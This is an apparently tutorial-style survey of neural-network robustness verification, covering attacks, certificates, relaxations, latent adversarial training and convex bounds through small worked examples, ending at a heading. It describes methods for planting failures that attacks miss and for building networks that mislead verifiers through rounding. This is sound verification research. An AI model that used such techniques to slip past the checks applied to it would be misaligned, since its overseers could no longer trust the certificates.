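# Relaxing the adversary's domain versus relaxing the network's function

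## Worst-case claims, attacks and certificates

A worst-case guarantee for a neural network is a proof that no input from a stated set makes the network misbehave. The usual evidence, an error rate on test data, is weaker because the rate can be very low while a few inputs still produce disastrous outputs. Worst-case guarantees matter most where an opponent can search for those inputs, or where a single failure is too harmful to accept, as in driving or medical diagnosis.

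A computer stores a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers. If each number can move up or down by at most 8 of its 256 levels, the picture has up to 17^3072 variants, far too many to check one by one. Researchers therefore replace the question with an easier one whose answer still bears on the original, and they call the replacement a relaxation. The term covers two different methods. Domain relaxation lets an imagined adversary choose from a larger or different set than the real inputs. Function relaxation replaces the network's computation with a simpler one that provably encloses it. Whether either method yields a guarantee depends on what the guarantee claims.

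### Networks, scores and thresholds

A feed-forward network turns an input into an output in stages, its layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The list of numbers that comes out of an inner layer is a hidden state. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of methods for certifying networks, use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs:

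z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂),  z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃,  y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0) produces the hidden state (1, 1), then the hidden state (4, 1), and then the output (4, −9). The classifier picks the class with the larger output, which here is the first.

A score s(x) measures how badly a network misbehaves on an input x. Higher scores are worse, and the behaviour counts as a failure when s(x) exceeds a threshold T. For a classifier, the natural score is the largest output among the wrong classes minus the output for the right class, with T = 0, since a positive score means that some wrong class has a larger output than the right one. Many papers on verification flip the sign, so that higher scores are better. Scores are harder to define when only a human judge can recognise the harm, and any guarantee is relative to the chosen score.

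The guarantee is also relative to a set X of allowed inputs. In most of the literature X contains everything within a distance ε of one given input, where the distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. The worst-case value is then the largest score over that set:

V = max { s(x) : x ∈ X }

"No allowed input fails" means exactly that V ≤ T.

### Bounds from below and from above

Nobody can compute V directly for a large network, but there are two ways to narrow down its value. In the small example, let both inputs range from −1 to 1 and suppose the first class is always correct. The score is y₂ − y₁, which equals −3z₃ − z₄.

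An attack is any procedure that searches X for a high score. The inputs (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0) give scores of −13, −11 and 0, respectively. All three inputs are in X, so the worst-case value V must be at least 0, the highest of these scores. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on V.

A certificate is a proved upper bound on V. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are at least zero for any input. Therefore −3z₃ − z₄ is at most zero, which proves V ≤ 0. The lower bound is also 0, so V is exactly 0 and no allowed input pushes the score above the threshold.

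On networks of useful size, the bounds from attacks and certificates tend not to meet. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) measured the gap for image classifiers by bounding how far a picture can be altered before its classification can change. The smallest alteration with which the attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest one the relaxed verifiers could certify as harmless. Neither method settled whether alterations between those sizes could change the classification. Verifiers have become tighter since then, but a gap still tends to remain.

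A single input with a score above T refutes a claim of safety, and anyone can confirm the score by running the network once. Even if a thousand attacks all end below T, V could still be above T, because the attacks only establish that V is at least the highest score they found.

### Adversarial training and its inner search

Attacks have a second use, in training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this its standard form. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss small, where the loss L is a smooth measure of error that plays the part of the score. Adversarial training makes the average of the worst-case loss small:

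min over θ of E [ max { L(θ, x′, y) : x′ ∈ X(x) } ]

E is the average over training examples, x is an example, y is its correct label, and X(x) is the set of allowed alterations of x. If the inner maximum is small for an example, by definition no allowed alteration of that example does much damage.

The inner maximum is the difficult part, because it is the same quantity as V. In practice people approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at an allowed input, uses the gradient to find which way to change each coordinate to raise the loss, takes a short step that way, and moves the result back into the allowed set if the step leaves it. It repeats this a fixed number of times, often from several random starting points. People then use the loss at the worst input it reaches in place of the true maximum.

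So adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the thing one cares about. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set it beside certified training, which minimises an upper bound instead:

loss at the input PGD found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified upper bound

Networks trained on the lower bound tend to be accurate and hard to attack, but also hard to certify. Training on the upper bound alone makes networks easier to certify but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Melis and colleagues report that the best current methods mix the two, although the mixture is neither an upper nor a lower bound. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a verifier checks the network after training, and the validity of its certificate does not depend on how the network was trained.

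### How much a failed attack is worth

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This gave them a reason to trust PGD, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They conceded that their experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

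Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such isolated points on purpose in *SoundnessBench*. They trained classifiers towards two conflicting goals, misclassifying one chosen input inside the allowed set and correctly classifying everything PGD found around it. They kept the margin of the planted error small, because a large one made the planted input easier for attacks to find. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack still succeeded, which left 206 planted failures in 26 networks. In each case, a known input proves that V exceeds T, but good attacks fail to find a misclassified input.

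These networks are artificial, so the number is not an estimate of how often ordinary training leaves hidden failures. But it does show that a network can have failures even when a strong attack finds none.

Averages can also hide weak points. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) picked training pictures close to a decision boundary, relabelled each as the runner-up class, and trained a network adversarially on the altered data. A standard attack changed the network's answer on 36.82% of the ordinary pictures it had classified correctly. With the same budget, PGD restored the original label on 91.10% of the planted pictures whose false label the network had learned. Mislabelled pictures near a boundary are easy targets by design, so the second figure isn't a fair estimate of everyday risk, but it shows that a network can be much weaker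 at some points than its average suggests.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an allowed set, a score and a threshold, and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". Two properties matter, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define them crisply. A verifier is sound if the network really is safe whenever the answer is "safe". It is complete if the answer is "safe" whenever the network really is safe. (Kwiatkowska and Zhang ask more of a complete verifier: it must never answer "unknown", and its "unsafe" answers must be right as well.)

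Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "safe" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that an attack becomes a complete verifier if it answers "safe" whenever its search finds no failing input, since it can't find one where none exists. This verifier is unsound because the search can miss failing inputs that do exist, as Zhou and colleagues' planted failures illustrate.

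Some verifiers are both sound and complete, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with network size. Faster verifiers are sound but incomplete. They prove an upper bound on V, and if that bound is above T while V is below it, they return "unknown". Practical tools often run a quick attack first to catch easy failures before starting the slower proof.

The field treats a false "safe" verdict as far worse than an "unknown". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual competition for these tools gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Wrong answers are a real risk even for verifiers whose designs are sound on paper. Zhou and colleagues used their planted failures to expose bugs in three well-known ones, α,β-CROWN, Marabou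 and NeuralSAT.

Even a bug-free verifier is normally sound only for an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round, so they may compute a different function from the one the certificate covers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

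In writing on neural-network verification, "sound" without qualification has the verifier's meaning, but people who build bug-finding tools often use the word in the opposite sense. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) presents a logic in which a language model has to prove that a bug it reports is real, and calls the logic sound because "it never justifies a false alarm". Missed bugs don't count against soundness in this sense. A 2014 blog post about commercial tools for checking C code is titled *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover*. An attack on a neural network is sound as a bug finder, because every failure it reports is a real input with a real score, but it is unsound as a verifier.

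### Relaxation in the optimiser's sense

The word "relaxation" comes from mathematical optimisation, where it has an exact definition. Many references state it for minimisation. The worst-case value is a maximum, so the version to use is the one in Castelli (2021), in *Relaxations and Bounds*, a set of university lectures. Start from the problem of maximising s(x) over x in X. A second problem, that of maximising s′(x) over x in X′, is a relaxation of the first if

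(i) X ⊆ X′, so that the new feasible set contains the old one, and

(ii) s′(x) ≥ s(x) for every x in X, so that the new objective is nowhere lower on the old set.

These conditions make the relaxed maximum an upper bound on V. Let x* be the input in X with the highest score. It is also a candidate in the relaxed problem by (i), and its relaxed score is at least s(x*) by (ii), so the relaxed maximum is at least s(x*) = V.

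Castelli's example is to maximise x₁ + 0.64x₂ over non-negative integers, subject to two linear constraints. The true maximum is 5. The feasible point (2, 4) gives a lower bound of 4.56. Dropping the integer requirement enlarges the feasible set and makes the problem easy, and the new maximum of about 5.098 is an upper bound. It occurs at roughly (1.95, 4.92), which the original problem does not allow. In a safety problem, a point like that with a score above T would be a spurious failure, one that no allowed input reproduces.

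Each clause of the definition corresponds to one of the two relaxations. Domain relaxation uses only clause (i), keeping the objective and enlarging the set. The adversary might offer a pseudo-input, which is a description such as "an input that contains X" instead of a concrete input, or might set the hidden state directly, as in latent adversarial training. Function relaxation uses only clause (ii), keeping the set and raising the objective. Its main example is convex verification.

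Enlarging the domain even slightly can change whether a network is safe. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by no more than a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a network that is safe on the original set may have a failing input in the slightly larger one, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both count as right. For 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the original constraints exactly.

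A relaxation can satisfy both clauses and still give no guarantee. Ralphs, in *Computational Integer Programming*, warns his students that a relaxation "must be solved to optimality to yield a valid bound" (a proved upper bound on the relaxed maximum would also do). A search gives only a lower bound on the relaxed maximum. Since the relaxed maximum is at least V, that lower bound may fall on either side of V. A failed gradient search over the adversary's larger set therefore certifies nothing about the original inputs.

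## The two relaxations compared on a small network

A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to solve by hand, so anyone can check each estimate of its worst-case value against the truth. Let its score be

s(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

with allowed inputs X = [−1, 1] and threshold T = 0.8. The hidden state is the pair (h₁, h₂) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 0.5)), and the score is h₁ − 2h₂.

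When x is at most 0, both units output zero, so the score is zero. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first unit is on, and the score equals x. Above 0.5, the second unit lowers the score twice as fast as the first raises it, and the score equals 1 − x.

| Input x | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| −0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 |
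| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0 |

The worst-case value V is therefore 0.5, at x = 0.5, and the network is safe at T = 0.8.

This answer is exact because it covers every combination of units being on or off. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did the same for much larger networks by assigning a 0-or-1 variable to each ReLU that might switch. For one classifier of handwritten digits, their program found a failing alteration for 4.38% of the test pictures and proved that the rest had none. It could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs partly because a large fraction of the units were provably always on or always off, which left far fewer combinations to consider. When exact solving takes too long, people use search, bounds, or a different domain instead.

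### Gradient search on the allowed inputs

Suppose a gradient search starts at x = −0.5. Both units are off there, so the score and its gradient are both zero. The search can't move and returns 0, which is a correct but loose lower bound on V. If T were 0.48, the network would fail on every input between 0.48 and 0.52, and this search would miss all of them.

The obvious remedy is to try several random starting points. With small enough steps, any start above 0 leads to the peak, so half the starting points in X succeed. Ten random starts would all fail only about once in a thousand tries. In a large network, though, nobody knows what share of starting points would succeed.

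Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that searches often fail for superficial reasons in ordinary image classifiers. When a classifier is very confident, its loss can be so close to zero that the computed gradient is useless. Aiming the attack at the second most likely class cut one network's accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. Taking more steps also helped. A network with an unusually strong penalty on large weights kept 7.11% accuracy against five steps of PGD, but less than 0.1% against 100.

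A ReLU that is off passes no gradient back, even if a slightly larger change to the input would turn it on. They therefore also tried computing the gradient as if each ReLU were softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape. This helped on some of their networks, but it isn't guaranteed to help. On the small network, the plain softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), gives a slope of about −0.16 at x = −0.5, which sends the search left, away from the peak. A sharper softplus gives a positive slope there and leads the search close to the peak.

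### Bounding the score from above

Function relaxation leaves the allowed inputs unchanged and puts an upper bound on the score. The version that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each unit. Over X, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5, so the score h₁ − 2h₂ is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is valid but exceeds T = 0.8, so a verifier that uses it must return "unknown".

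The bound is loose because it combines values that never occur together. The first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1, where the second unit outputs 0.5, not 0. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) illustrates the same problem with a two-input classifier. Its true worst-case score is −0.3, safely below its threshold of 0, but interval bounds give 0.6.

The triangle relaxation, which encloses the graph of each ReLU in the smallest triangle that will hold it, does better because it keeps track of x. On X it gives

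s(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side rises until x = 0.5 and then falls, so its maximum is 0.75. This is below 0.8, so it is a certificate.

The relaxed problem reaches its maximum at the hidden state (0.75, 0). The real network produces (0.5, 0) at the same input, and no other input produces (0.75, 0) either, since h₁ = 0.75 requires x = 0.75, where h₂ is 0.25. The state (0.75, 0) is therefore unreachable, meaning that no allowed input produces it. Something similar happens in language models. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a hidden state altered by adding a steering vector.

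Unreachable states loosen the bound, which can prevent the verifier from reaching an answer, but they do not invalidate a certificate. If T were 0.6, the bound of 0.75 would be too high to certify the network, and the relaxed problem would have a failure at x = 0.5. That input is allowed, but its real score is 0.5, so the failure would be spurious. Splitting the input range at 0 and bounding each half separately would lower the bound to exactly 0.5.

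A bound also depends on how a network is built, not just on the function it computes. Consider a second network with the score

ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x))

This equals s(x) at every input in X. Its two inner ReLUs never output a negative number, so interval bounds give 0.5, the exact answer. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions can be built as networks that a relaxation bounds exactly. It proves that even for a function as simple as the larger of two inputs, no finite ReLU network has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs.

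On larger networks, the gap between search and bound varies widely. Salman and colleagues trained one digit classifier with a method designed to make certification easy. PGD found failures for 13.39% of its test pictures, an exact solver found them for 14.45%, and the tightest triangle relaxation failed to certify 17.24%. On another network of the same shape, which they trained with ordinary adversarial training, PGD found failures for 15.86% of the pictures, while the same relaxation failed to certify 61.59%.

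Intervals can do even worse. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests text classifiers against attacks that replace words with synonyms. For a classifier built on the Mamba architecture, without certified training, interval bounds certified no documents, and accuracy under attack was about 50%. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

A verifier doesn't always need to find V exactly. On the small network, a search from a good starting point and the triangle bound together place V between 0.5 and 0.75, which settles the question at T = 0.8. The verifier in *E-Globe* (2026) also uses both upper and lower bounds, and stops early once it finds a failing input or proves a bound that rules one out.

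### A ball of hidden states

Domain relaxation changes what the adversary may choose but not the computation. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the adversary adds a vector of limited length to the hidden state, and training adjusts the network to behave well anyway. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that some failures are hard to trigger through inputs but easier from inside the network.

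The small network shows why this might help a search. At x = −0.5 the hidden state is (0, 0), and the search over inputs could not move from there. But the gradient of h₁ − 2h₂ with respect to the hidden state is (1, −2) everywhere, so a search over hidden states always has a direction to move in.

Let the adversary choose any hidden state within distance r of (0, 0), including states that the network cannot produce. Since the score is linear in the hidden state, its largest value over this ball is r times the length of the vector (1, −2):

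max = r·√(1² + 2²) = r√5

This maximum is exact, so any error in what it implies about real inputs comes from the choice of ball.

With r = 0.2, the maximum over the ball is 0.447, below the true worst-case value of 0.5. The ball is too small to include (0.5, 0), the hidden state where the true worst case occurs. If T were 0.48, the network would fail at x = 0.5, but every hidden state in the ball would pass. Someone who treated the ball's maximum as a bound on real behaviour would wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

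With r = 0.4, the maximum is 0.894, which exceeds T = 0.8. No real input scores above 0.5, so this is a spurious failure. The adversary's best choice is roughly (0.18, −0.36), which no real input can produce because a ReLU can't output a negative number.

A radius of 0.3 gives 0.671, which is between V and T = 0.8, so the verdict happens to be right. But this ball doesn't include (0.5, 0) either, and without knowing V, nobody could tell this radius from one that is too small.

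To include every reachable state, a ball around (0, 0) must extend to (1, 0.5), the state that x = 1 produces. That takes a radius of √1.25, or about 1.118, and raises the maximum to 2.5. The maximum is now a sound upper bound on V, but it is useless because interval bounds already gave 1. The smallest ball that holds all the reachable states, centred at (0.5, 0.25), lowers the maximum to 1.25, which is still looser than the interval bound.

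Casper and colleagues knew that an adversary might push the network into irrelevant states. To reduce the risk, they clipped each altered activation to the range of values in the current batch of training examples. On the small network, clipping would rule out negative values and lower the largest score at r = 0.4 from 0.894 to at most 0.4. This would remove the spurious failure, but because 0.4 is less than V, the clipped set could still make an unsafe network look safe.

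People who use LAT tend to choose the radius for its effect on training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried a range of values to choose it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a LAT run with a fixed limit of 6.0 at each of four layers. Neither procedure checks whether the ball includes the states that real prompts produce, so good behaviour throughout the ball does not prove good behaviour on every real prompt. This limits what LAT can prove and is not a criticism of it as a training method.

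### A larger range of inputs

We can also let the adversary choose from a larger range of inputs, say [−1, 2] instead of [−1, 1]. The score keeps falling after x = 1 and reaches −1 at x = 2, so the maximum is still 0.5, at x = 0.5. That input is in the original range and the score function hasn't changed, so this maximum is exactly V.

Enlarging the range loosens the computed bounds, although the network and its worst-case value stay the same. The first unit can now output as much as 2, so the triangle relaxation's upper bound on h₁ changes from (x + 1)/2 to 2(x + 1)/3. Its bound on the score rises from 0.75 to 1.0, so it can no longer provide a certificate at T = 0.8. The interval bound on the score rises from 1 to 2.

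Gradient search from x = −0.5 still returns 0, because the score around that point remains flat. Random starts do slightly better, since two thirds of the larger range leads to the peak, compared with half of the original range. But the search may also end at an input outside X, where a high score isn't a failure of the original problem.

Training can benefit from a larger range for a different reason. The method in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) runs its training attacks over much larger domains than those it will verify. The idea is that a network with a wide safety margin is easier to certify.

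### Containment and bounding are separate conditions

These results follow from two inequalities. Let R be the set of reachable hidden states, and let g be the part of the network that turns a hidden state into a score. In the example g(h) = h₁ − 2h₂. The worst-case value V is the maximum of g over R. If H is any set that contains R, and U is a proved upper bound on g over H, then

V ≤ max of g over H ≤ U

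The first inequality needs containment, the condition that the relaxed set includes everything real inputs can produce. The second needs only a valid proof about g on H, whether or not H contains R. The same argument works for inputs, with X in place of R and a larger range in place of H.

Either step can loosen the bound. For the ball of radius 1.118, the maximum over the set is exact, so all the slack between 0.5 and 2.5 comes from enlarging the set. For the input range [−1, 2], enlarging the set adds no slack, so all the slack between 0.5 and 1.0 comes from the triangle bound.

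A search over H has no fixed place in this chain, because the score it finds can be above or below V. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) uses such a search in a training method called TAPS. The method computes interval bounds for the first part of a network to get a box containing every reachable hidden state, then runs PGD inside the box.

On the small network the box is 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5. Suppose PGD starts at (0, 0) and changes each coordinate by 0.1 per step. After three steps it is at (0.3, 0) with a score of 0.3, below V. After ten steps it is at (1, 0) with a score of 1, twice V. Mao and colleagues accept this because the box overestimates the loss and the search underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. They describe the resulting estimate as not necessarily sound and use it only for training. A high score from such a search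 also doesn't mean much by itself. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that strong adversarial hidden states are easy to find when the containing set is loose.

A proved bound can also mislead if it covers only part of the region. Müller and colleagues train networks with a method called SABR, which runs PGD and then computes interval bounds only on a small box around the point PGD found. Suppose the box extends 0.2 to each side. If PGD stalls at x = −0.5, the box is [−0.7, −0.3] and the bound is 0, which is correct for every input in the box but below V, which is 0.5. If PGD reaches the peak, the box is [0.3, 0.7] and the bound is 0.7, which is above V. Müller and colleagues say that SABR doesn't generally give a sound bound for the whole region, and they verify the full region separately after training.

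The gap matters more when people present the certificate itself as the guarantee. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, examined certificates for text classifiers. A common approach turns a sentence into a vector and proves that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a small ball around it. The proof covers infinitely many vectors, but few of them correspond to real sentences, and a rephrasing of the original sentence may fall outside the ball. Smaller balls are easier to verify but cover fewer rephrasings. Casadio and colleagues therefore built regions around groups of rephrased sentences and separately measured how often verification succeeded and how well the regions captured new rephrasings.

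Sometimes only approximate containment is possible. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a generative model to learn which alterations of an input are realistic. It counts a real altered input as covered if the learned set has a member within some distance δ of it. This is a reasonable test of a learned set, but a bound computed over the set needs an added allowance to cover inputs just outside it. On the small network, if the set contains all of X except the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, every missing input is within 0.1 of the set, but the maximum score falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The score never changes faster than x does, so adding 0.1 gives a valid bound. A large network's score can change much faster than its input, so the allowance may be too large to be useful.

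The table below shows what a result on a relaxed set implies about X, with values from the small network. In every case, a score above T is a real failure if the original network produces it on an allowed input.

| Relaxed set | Search | Exact maximum | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains everything real inputs can produce | May be above or below V. A low result proves nothing, and a high one may be spurious. *Box of hidden states: 0.3 after three steps, 1 after ten.* | At least V. If it is at most T, X is safe. If it is above T, the question stays open. *Ball of radius 1.118: 2.5. Inputs [−1, 2]: 0.5.* | At least V. If it is at most T, X is safe. If it is above T, the question stays open. *Triangle bound on [−1, 1]: 0.75. On [−1, 2]: 1.0.* |
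| Leaves something out | May be above or below V. A low result proves nothing, and a high one may be spurious. *Ball of radius 0.2, stopped at its centre: 0.* | May be above or below V. A low result describes only the set itself. *Ball of radius 0.2: 0.447. Radius 0.4: 0.894.* | May be above or below V. A low result certifies only the set itself. *Interval bound on [−0.7, −0.3]: 0. On [0.3, 0.7]: 0.7.* |

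## Relaxing the function: upper bounds from convex verification

Function relaxation took a few lines of arithmetic on a network with two hidden units. For networks with thousands or millions of units, the standard procedure is to write the network as a list of constraints, loosen the ones that make the problem hard, and compute an upper bound on the score under the loosened constraints.

### The network as a list of constraints

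Write h⁰ for the input and hᵏ for the hidden state after layer k. Each layer forms weighted sums z and applies ReLU to each of them, so a network with L hidden layers amounts to these equations:

h⁰ = x, with x in X

zᵏ = Wᵏhᵏ⁻¹ + bᵏ  for k = 1, …, L

hᵏ = ReLU(zᵏ)  for k = 1, …, L

s = c · hᴸ + c₀

Wᵏ and bᵏ are the weights and constants of layer k, while c and c₀ turn the last hidden state into a score. Any values that satisfy all the equations describe a real run of the network on an allowed input, so the largest s under these constraints is exactly V. A classifier needs one such problem for each wrong class, because its score is the largest of several differences between outputs.

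Optimisation software handles the weighted sums well because they are linear, but the ReLU equations are an obstacle. The graph of ReLU bends at zero, so a point halfway between two real runs is usually not a real run. The set of real runs is therefore not convex (a convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points). Finding V exactly is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Convex verification therefore replaces each ReLU equation with inequalities that enclose its graph in a convex region.

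### Enclosing each ReLU

The region depends on how far the unit's input z can range. Suppose the verifier has proved that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and h = z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and h = 0. Neither case needs any relaxation. When the range includes both signs, the triangle relaxation replaces h = ReLU(z) with

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

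The upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). No smaller convex region contains the whole graph over this range. The error is largest at z = 0, where the real output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l). This maximum is 0.5 for a range of −1 to 1 and 5 for a range of −10 to 10, so the relaxation is much tighter when the range is narrow.

To find the ranges, the verifier treats each unit's input as the output of a shorter network and bounds it from above and below by the same procedure. It works forward from the first layer, because the triangles in each layer depend on the ranges before it. Salman and colleagues point out that looseness in an early layer loosens all the later bounds. They also note that a practical network can require solving millions of these smaller problems, which makes the computation needed for each bound important.

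### Three ways to compute the bound

The main methods differ in how much of each triangle they keep, and a single unit is enough to compare them. Let z range from −1 to 1, let h = ReLU(z), and consider two scores, h − z/2 and z/2 − h. These equal |z|/2 and −|z|/2, so their true maxima are 0.5 and 0.

With interval bounds, h is at most 1 and −z/2 is at most 0.5, so the first score is at most 1.5. Interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, which makes them attractive for training, where every example needs a new bound at every step.

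Backward linear propagation bounds each ReLU graph with one line above and one below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The method works back from the score towards the input, replacing each h with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. This leaves a linear expression in the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute one coordinate at a time.

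For h − z/2, the substitution gives (z + 1)/2 − z/2 = 0.5, which is exact. For z/2 − h, it gives (½ − α)z, which is at most |½ − α|. This bound is 0.5 when the slope α is 0 or 1, and equals the true value of 0 when α is ½. Early versions such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ made the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lower line's slope more freely, and α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad slope only makes the bound looser.

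Linear programming keeps all three sides of every triangle and finds the exact maximum of the relaxed problem. With the same ranges, its bound is never looser than that of backward propagation, because the two lower sides of the triangle together imply every line αz. But solving a linear program for each bound is far slower than a backward pass on a graphics processor (GPU).

| Method | What it keeps of each ReLU | Cost | Bound on h − z/2 (true maximum 0.5) | Bound on z/2 − h (true maximum 0) |
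|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Smallest and largest output | About two runs of the network | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Backward linear propagation | One line above and one below | A backward pass for each bound | 0.5 | 0.5 with slope 0 or 1, 0 with slope ½ |
| Linear programming | The whole triangle | A linear program for each bound | 0.5 | 0 |

### Why the relaxed maximum is a sound bound

When the real network runs on any allowed input x, every weighted sum satisfies its equation, every z lies in its proved range, and every output h lies on the ReLU graph, which the triangle contains. Every such run therefore satisfies all the relaxed constraints and keeps its real score, so the relaxed maximum is at least V.

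This argument holds even if the triangles are loose, but it requires proved ranges for the units' inputs. Suppose someone runs a thousand test inputs and estimates that a unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, but another allowed input gives z = 2. The top side of the triangle then limits h to 1.5 at that input, although the real output is 2. The relaxed problem therefore excludes a real run of the network, and its maximum may be lower than V.

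### Why it matters how the solver stops

A large linear program can take many steps to solve, so people often stop the solver early. Whether the unfinished result is a valid bound depends on which problem the solver was working on, the primal or the dual.

A primal solver looks for a point that satisfies the constraints and has a high score. If it stops early, its score may be below the maximum, so that score is not an upper bound. For example, when maximizing h − z/2, the solver might stop at z = 0 and h = 0.25. This point lies inside the triangle and scores 0.25, but the true maximum is 0.5.

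A dual solver attaches a price to each constraint instead. Let a ≥ 0 be the price for the top side of the triangle, h ≤ (z + 1)/2, and consider the expression

h − z/2 + a·[(z + 1)/2 − h]

The bracket is never negative where the constraint holds, so the expression is at least as large as the score at every point in the triangle. We can now ignore the triangle and maximise the expression over the whole box, with h from 0 to 1 and z from −1 to 1. We can optimise h and z separately, and for a between 0 and 1 the maximum is 1.5 − a.

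Each of these multipliers gives a valid upper bound, a property called weak duality. Setting a = 0 gives 1.5, the interval bound. A solver that stops at a = 0.5 has a bound of 1.0, which is loose but proved, and a = 1 gives 0.5, the exact answer. Weak duality also holds well beyond linear programs. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) uses it for a more general class of convex problems, where any dual solution that satisfies the dual constraints also certifies an upper bound.

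Duality also explains why backward linear propagation doesn't need a solver. Salman and colleagues showed that CROWN corresponds to setting the dual variables in a single backward pass, using Wong and Kolter's 2018 method. These values are usually not optimal, but the bound is still valid.

### The limit that Salman and colleagues found

By 2019 there were many verifiers of this kind, some of which solved the relaxed problem and some a dual. One family of dual methods attached Lagrange multipliers directly to the original equations h = ReLU(z), without first replacing them with triangles. Salman and colleagues proved that this does not improve the best bound, although it had seemed to be an advantage. The best bound from that dual equals the best bound from the tightest layer-by-layer convex relaxation, which for ReLU is the triangle. Solving the dual of the triangle problem gives the same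 value. The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and several other common functions.

They then measured how much this shared limit matters by solving the relaxed problem exactly for every unit in a range of networks. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 CPU-years. The gap between attacks and certificates was a factor of 1.5 to 5, as described earlier, for digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training. It was below 1.5 for digit classifiers trained on the relaxed bound, and between 1.5 and 2 for classifiers of small colour pictures. These estimates come from only ten pictures in each dataset.

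Solving the relaxed problem exactly certified more pictures than the faster dual method, but still left many safe ones uncertified. On the adversarially trained digit classifier, the dual method left 71.34% of the test pictures uncertified, and the exact solution of the triangle relaxation left 61.59%. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit put the true failure rate between 16.25% and 34.37%. So for at least 27% of the test pictures, the network was safe but the relaxation was too loose to prove it.

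### Joint constraints and branching

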